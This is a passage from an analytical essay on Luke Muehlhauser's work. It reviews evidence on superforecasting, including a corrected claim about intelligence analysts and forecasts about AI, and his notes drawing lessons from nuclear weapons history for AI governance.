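It is also unclear how much accuracy the agencies gave up. Samotin and colleagues describe the market as more accurate than traditional reports, but Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, disputes the study behind this claim. The reports seldom gave numbers, so five outside analysts had to infer probabilities from them. The reports scored better when the analysts reading them were better forecasters themselves, which suggests that the scores partly reflected the analysts' own skill.

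### The correction of March 2022

The post originally included a well-known claim that superforecasters were 30% better than intelligence analysts. The figure goes back at least to November 2013, when columnist David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post that the top forecasters had beaten the average analyst by about that much, even though the analysts could read intercepted messages and other secret data. Later writers, including Tetlock's team, attributed the figure to a study by the IARPA programme manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues.

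On March 6, 2022, the research consultancy Arb published *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review that called the claim a common misconception. Open Philanthropy had funded the review, and Muehlhauser had commented on it. He removed the claim from his post the next day.

Goldstein's study compared intelligence analysts' forecasts with Good Judgment's on 139 questions from the tournament's third year. The analysts traded on an internal prediction market, while the Good Judgment forecasters stated probabilities directly. An algorithm then weighted those probabilities by each forecaster's past accuracy and other traits, and pushed the combined result towards 0 or 1. The algorithm's forecasts were 34.7% more accurate than the market's, but this does not show that superforecasters were better than analysts, for two main reasons.

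The Good Judgment forecasts came from a mixture of ordinary volunteers and superforecasters. Arb initially got this wrong in its review and changed the wording after a reader objected.

The two groups' forecasts were also combined differently, Good Judgment's by an algorithm and the analysts' through a prediction market. When Good Judgment forecasters used a market too, they did about as well as the analysts. Some of the gap probably came from the algorithm, then, and nobody knows how the analysts would have scored with it. The algorithm was also chosen after the results of many had been compared, though several others came within 2% of it.

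Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of Good Judgment Inc., conceded that no data directly compared superforecasters with the analysts. They instead pointed out that in the fourth year, a market of only superforecasters did about as well as the algorithm that had beaten the analysts' market a year earlier. This indirect comparison is suggestive, but it combines results from two different sets of questions.

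Muehlhauser's correction was incomplete. The post's advice to small organisations still includes the claim that the superforecasters at Good Judgment Inc. "out-predicted intelligence community analysts". The choice between superforecasters and subject experts depends on that claim, though the case for superforecasters over ordinary forecasters does not. Arb found few studies that compared superforecasters with subject experts. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

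### Questions ten years ahead

Most of the tournament's forecasts looked one to six months ahead, while a grantmaker in AI governance often needs to look ten years ahead or more. Muehlhauser admits in a footnote that nobody knows how well superforecasting works over such long periods. He had a hunch that long-range forecasts could be well calibrated even if their resolution was poor. Such forecasts, like Anna's, could still help somebody decide how much to spend on preparing for a disaster.

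Muehlhauser had already looked for better evidence in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). He searched for past forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that he could learn little from them. Many were too vague to judge. A forecast from 1964, for example, predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without specifying how accurate they had to be. Others were precise but hard to check, and most gave no probabilities. There was also no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so it was hard to tell skilled forecasts from easy ones.

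The study, which Open Philanthropy published, contains one encouraging result from the tournament. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at picking the more likely side, while superforecasters were well above chance and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser says this is compatible with accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods, but a one-year result is weak evidence about forecasts ten or twenty years out.

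Later evidence came from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 of slow changes over 5, 10 and 25 years, such as whether states would get nuclear weapons or change their borders. Open Philanthropy helped fund the analysis. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* discusses the results and reports AUC scores. An AUC score is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the event happened than to one where it did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 25-year questions about nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89.

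These scores are impressive, and they measure how well forecasters separated the cases, which is where Muehlhauser expected them to be weak. But *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* suggests that the questions may have been fairly easy. The specialists' lead on nuclear weapons also grew with the time horizon, though they had no advantage on borders. This is a reason to include subject experts in long-range forecasts rather than rely only on generalists with good short-term records.

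### Forecasts about AI, and forecasts by AI

AI has moved so fast that forecasts about it can fail within months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated that progress most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. AI experts came closer but also underestimated progress.

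This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to use superforecasters to plan for transformative AI, because it appeared on short-range questions with clear answers. It also fits a suggestion in Arb's review that expertise might matter more in machine learning than in other fields. However, faster progress than expected makes many forecasts fail together, so several misses may amount to one mistake about the trend. Most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

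Some forecasts also overestimated the pace of events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid AI development in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised that figure to about 75%.

AI systems have meanwhile caught up with the best human forecasters on standard questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which is not a statistically significant difference. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute also found in July that AI had probably reached parity with skilled humans on its ForecastBench test.

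Some ForecastBench questions give forecasters a market price to start from. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that no human or AI forecaster had reliably beaten that price, so a tie on those questions may be weak evidence about independent judgement. There are signs of such judgement elsewhere. A founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months.

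These systems make Muehlhauser's third step much cheaper. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. But Alexander lists conditional forecasts, which Muehlhauser recommended to organisations weighing a decision, among the tasks that AI has not yet been shown to do well.

His other alternative, prediction markets, has also become more practical. In 2021 he called them "mostly illegal in the US", but in 2026 Alexander describes them as a multi-billion-dollar industry with the president's son as an adviser. Wider access alone does not make them more accurate than superforecasting. *Crowd Prediction Systems* compared a market with team-based polls and found no significant difference between them, while small groups of elite forecasters beat larger crowds.

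## Notes on nuclear history and what they suggest for AI governance

Forecasts can help a grantmaker prepare for an event, but they don't show which policies would make it turn out better. Muehlhauser looked for clues in the history of nuclear weapons, another powerful technology that governments had to learn to control. He shared notes from this reading on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Little of it appears on his blog, where his posts from October 2021 to May 2025 don't cover nuclear history.

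### Clips from nuclear histories

In 2013, while he ran MIRI, Muehlhauser asked in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* whether political and corporate leaders would handle the arrival of human-level AI well without special efforts by people worried about the risks. He set out a hopeful argument that AI will probably give visible signs before it becomes dangerous, that leaders will respond with safety measures, and that the measures will work. He credited the argument's structure to the researcher Carl Shulman.

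Muehlhauser doubted every step. He thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI would arrive without visible signs, that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and that their safety measures would probably be inadequate. In a follow-up that June, *Elites and AI*, he answered the question with "probably not".

Muehlhauser asked readers for historical events that resembled AI risk in some important way, and listed nuclear weapons first among his own suggestions. That September he began listening to audiobooks, most of them chosen for their case studies of policy-making, power, scientific research and new technology, and he posted passages from them in the same discussion. He described this as the collection stage of the project and left the analysis for later.

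Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control*, a history of accidents with US nuclear weapons, was one of five books Muehlhauser rated outstanding. He also took clips from three of Richard Rhodes's histories. One clip from *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* concerns the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. Roosevelt demanded action, and an aide set up a meeting with the Army, the Navy and the Bureau of Standards. When the scientists asked for money for experiments, the Army's representative launched into a tirade. The episode fits Muehlhauser's doubts about leaders, since the president took the warning seriously but an official further down still resisted it.

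Readers drew opposite lessons from this history. One was reassured that governments had used only two nuclear weapons in war while owning more than 10,000. Another replied that almost destroying ourselves does not reflect well on our abilities. The first reader also expected people to check risks more carefully than the Manhattan Project had checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. A reader suggested in reply that people were becoming less careful, because the Manhattan Project scientists had at least been curious about the answer, whereas a later safety review of an American particle collider read like public relations.

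### Mueller's *Atomic Obsession*

Muehlhauser moved from collecting material to evaluating it in *Notes on 'Atomic Obsession' (2009)*. He posted the notes on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2019 as lukeprog, the account that had posted "Hi, I'm Luke Muehlhauser" in 2017. He wrote that he was reading about nuclear weapons to find lessons for governing powerful AI.

John Mueller, who wrote the book, is a national security scholar at Ohio State University. He is less worried than many specialists about nuclear terrorism, proliferation and arms races, as Arms Control Wonk's *Nuclear Terrorism Event at CATO* points out. He argues that nuclear weapons have had little effect on history, while fear of them has led governments into wasteful and sometimes deadly policies. He thinks nuclear weapons have been useless in war because commanders never found a target that conventional weapons could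 not hit about as well.

Muehlhauser found Mueller's book fairly contrarian but agreed with much of it. He concluded that nuclear weapons had turned out less important than most people in the 1940s expected, and probably less important than he had thought a year earlier. The table gives his reactions to some of its claims.

| Mueller's claim | Muehlhauser's reaction |
|---|---|
| Japan would probably have surrendered without the atomic bombs | True, at least for a conditional surrender; Japan was seeking Soviet mediation about a month before Hiroshima |
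| The bomb spread far more slowly than people predicted | True, though the causes are harder to assess |
| People overestimate how easily a country can build a bomb | Probably true; Pakistan needed decades |
| Nuclear weapons are not crucial status symbols | Russia, North Korea and Libya are exceptions |
| Terrorists are extremely unlikely to get an atomic bomb | Seems true |
| There is probably no true black market in nuclear materials | Less sure; states reported 12 thefts or losses of highly enriched uranium from 1993 to 2018, but the total was too small for even a weak bomb |
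| Efforts to keep the bomb from "rogue states" have cost more lives than nuclear explosions | True; he also wonders whether the world would be safer if Taiwan had the bomb |

Nuclear weapons spread slowly, and Muehlhauser thought their high cost and low usefulness probably explained this at least as well as nonproliferation efforts did. That makes their history less encouraging for anyone who hopes to limit dangerous AI. AI has uses in almost every business, so governments and companies have strong reasons to acquire it even if they never want a weapon.

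### Deterrence and arms races

Muehlhauser disagreed most with Mueller about deterrence. Mueller argues that nuclear weapons were not needed to prevent a third world war. Muehlhauser found him overconfident, noting that the Second World War followed soon after the First, even though everyone had seen the devastation. By 1945 Stalin had taken half of Europe and had far more troops there than all Western European countries combined. He might have gone further if the United States had not had the bomb. Later Soviet leaders seriously explored options for a new European war.

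None of this shows that the bomb kept the peace, and Muehlhauser accepted that Mueller might be right. He was less critical of the claim that weapons and arms races do not cause wars. It seemed mostly true to him from the First World War onwards, except for the 2003 Iraq War, which the US government publicly justified as a way to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons.

A reader of the notes replied that researchers still disagree about arms races. The reader quoted a summary of a 2005 study by Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, which found that an arms race came before only 13 of the 79 wars fought between 1816 and 1992. Of 174 pairs of strategic rivals, 25 had an arms race before a war.

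The same study found that arms races made both military disputes and war more likely between rivals. About five wars in six began without an arms race, which seems to support Mueller, but that figure doesn't measure how dangerous an arms race is once it starts. Arms races can precede few wars because they are rare, and still raise the risk of war. The study also counted arms races that ended peacefully, which earlier work missed by looking only at countries already in a dispute.

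The reader described three ways in which an arms race could lead to war:

- A country can't tell whether its rival's weapons are for attack or defence, so it arms in response and both feel less safe.
- Deterrence becomes so expensive that a country prefers to fight now and spend less later.
- A country attacks because it expects its rival to become stronger.

The third seems most relevant to AI, because a government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to act first.

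Nuclear weapons may have changed the pattern. A study by Sample, which the reader also quoted, found that arms races made war more likely only before the Second World War. In its model, the probability of war fell to 5% when nuclear weapons were present during a mutual military build-up. Gibler and colleagues found no wars between two nuclear-armed states, but such pairs had more military disputes short of war. Perhaps leaders take more small risks when they believe that neither side will start a full-scale war. This evidence favours Muehlhauser's view of deterrence over Mueller's, but it is correlational, and the Cold War differed from earlier periods in many other ways.

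*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to apply deterrence directly to AI, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each major power would be able to attack the others' critical AI infrastructure, and this threat could deter any of them from trying to dominate the rest with superintelligent AI. Deterrence is also the part of nuclear history that Muehlhauser and Mueller found hardest to agree on.

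### Accidents

Another of Muehlhauser's reservations about the book was that it contains little about the outcomes that worried him most, large-scale nuclear war and nuclear winter. Those are the nuclear events most likely to pass his 15% threshold for a catastrophe that changes the course of history. He also worried that the apparently perfect safety and security record of nuclear weapons would eventually end.

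Readers pointed out that the record is perfect only if you count nuclear explosions alone. Conventional explosives inside nuclear weapons went off in accidents in 1958 and 1968. In 2007 a US crew loaded several nuclear weapons onto a bomber by mistake, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours. Four crews had failed to check whether the missiles carried nuclear warheads.

The readers disagreed about the most famous case, a 1961 accident in which a bomber carrying two four-megaton bombs broke up over North Carolina. According to a declassified report, a safety switch worked on one bomb. On the other, the crash turned the switch's indicator to "armed" but also damaged the contacts that the bomb needed to explode. One reader concluded that only luck had prevented a nuclear explosion. Another cited two authors who say the bomb was not close to exploding, because the battery that powered its firing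 system never switched on. If experts still dispute how close a bomb came to exploding decades after they examined the wreckage, the absence of past disasters is weak evidence that a complex system is safe.

### Spies and secrecy

Mueller also argues that the spies who stole American atomic secrets did not speed up the Soviet programme significantly. Muehlhauser disagreed, partly because Mueller himself concedes that they sped it up by a year or two. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviets basic facts about how to make a plutonium bomb. The most common scholarly estimate Muehlhauser had seen was that Fuchs's spying saved them 18 months or more.

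The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years. If Fuchs saved the Soviets 18 months, he shortened that monopoly by more than a quarter, from about five and a half years. Muehlhauser added that this is uncertain, because without Fuchs's help the Soviets would probably have used uranium and might have finished just as quickly.

A similar leak could matter a great deal in AI, where a developer with a lead has time to make a system safe before rivals catch up. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord used the Soviet case to argue against leaving safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. Ord expects key ideas to leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed the bomb, so the leader would have little time left for safety. Ord's conclusion supports the advice Muehlhauser gives in his replies to critics, which is to begin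 safety research decades ahead, though Muehlhauser does not draw that lesson in the notes.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Muehlhauser points out that the discovery of Soviet spies in 1946 greatly affected US law on atomic energy and may have affected attempts at international control. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz also reviews, argue that secrecy can damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust countries need to cooperate. An AI company that guards its research closely might therefore protect its lead but make an agreement with rivals harder to reach.

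### Treaties and AI chips

According to Mueller, countries reduce their weapons fastest when each side feels free to reverse any cut it later regrets, and formal agreements probably just slow the process. Muehlhauser did not know whether this was true. He thought security treaties might have contributed little or even done net harm, but he guessed that Mueller somewhat underrated efforts to control nuclear weapons. Even Mueller praises the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons.

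Muehlhauser thought these claims deserved attention from people considering international control of AI technologies, such as specialised chips for machine learning. If Mueller is right, governments might make more progress in controlling chips through informal limits than through a binding treaty.

That argument depends on how easily a country can recover if the other side cheats. A country that has scrapped too many warheads can build more while its remaining ones still deter an attack. But one that has limited its chips might find that a rival has already trained a much stronger system, and might never catch up. It would therefore have good reason to insist on inspections and binding terms from the start.

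Several proposals in Hatz's review treat advanced chips as the equivalent of the uranium and plutonium needed for a bomb. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", for example, would have participating countries regulate the most capable AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips to countries that stay out. Critics worry that such an arrangement would divide the world into countries with advanced AI and countries without it, a complaint people also make about the nuclear regime.

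Nuclear history gives some idea of when countries accept limits of this kind. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the later Non-Proliferation Treaty did better because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further.

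This account fits Mueller's suspicion that much of the success against proliferation would have happened anyway. Treaties can still be useful, since countries that want restraint need a way to check on one another. But the account suggests that an AI agreement has little chance while one side believes it would lock in the other's lead.

Muehlhauser later published *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* from his lukeprog account on July 16, 2021, and four days later he invited applications to a new Open Philanthropy fellowship in technology policy. From his nuclear reading, he had suspected that nuclear security contained some highly cost-effective projects, but that finding them might take a lot of hard-won expertise. This is one possible reason to invest in people, but he did not connect the remark to AI, so its link to the fellowship is only an inference.

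Muehlhauser's judgement about which policies work mattered to others too, because a mistaken lesson from nuclear history could have affected a large part of a small field. In a 2022 blog post, he wrote that he suspected effective altruists provided at least 40% of all funding for work on potential existential risks from AI.

### How far the analogy goes

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI governance. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Private companies develop much of AI, software is hard to detect, and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. The works mostly accept that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, although countries could have one over military AI.

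Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful because most of its benefits do not depend on close similarity. Researchers can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence and to learn from policies that failed. It can also make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Between 1944 and 1951, for example, influential people seriously considered giving an international organisation control of dangerous nuclear technology, an idea that would normally have seemed naive.

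A weakness of this defence is that Hatz counts it as a valuable lesson when a nuclear policy doesn't suit AI, so the comparison seems to succeed whether or not the two technologies are alike. Citing a failed plan from the 1940s can also make a new proposal sound respectable without making it more likely to work. The comparison is more informative when it supports a specific, checkable claim, such as Muehlhauser's estimate of how much Fuchs's spying helped the Soviet Union.

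Ding studied cases in which the United States shared, or failed to share, nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Ding, sharing complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI developers would face the same problem if a safety method revealed how their most capable systems work.
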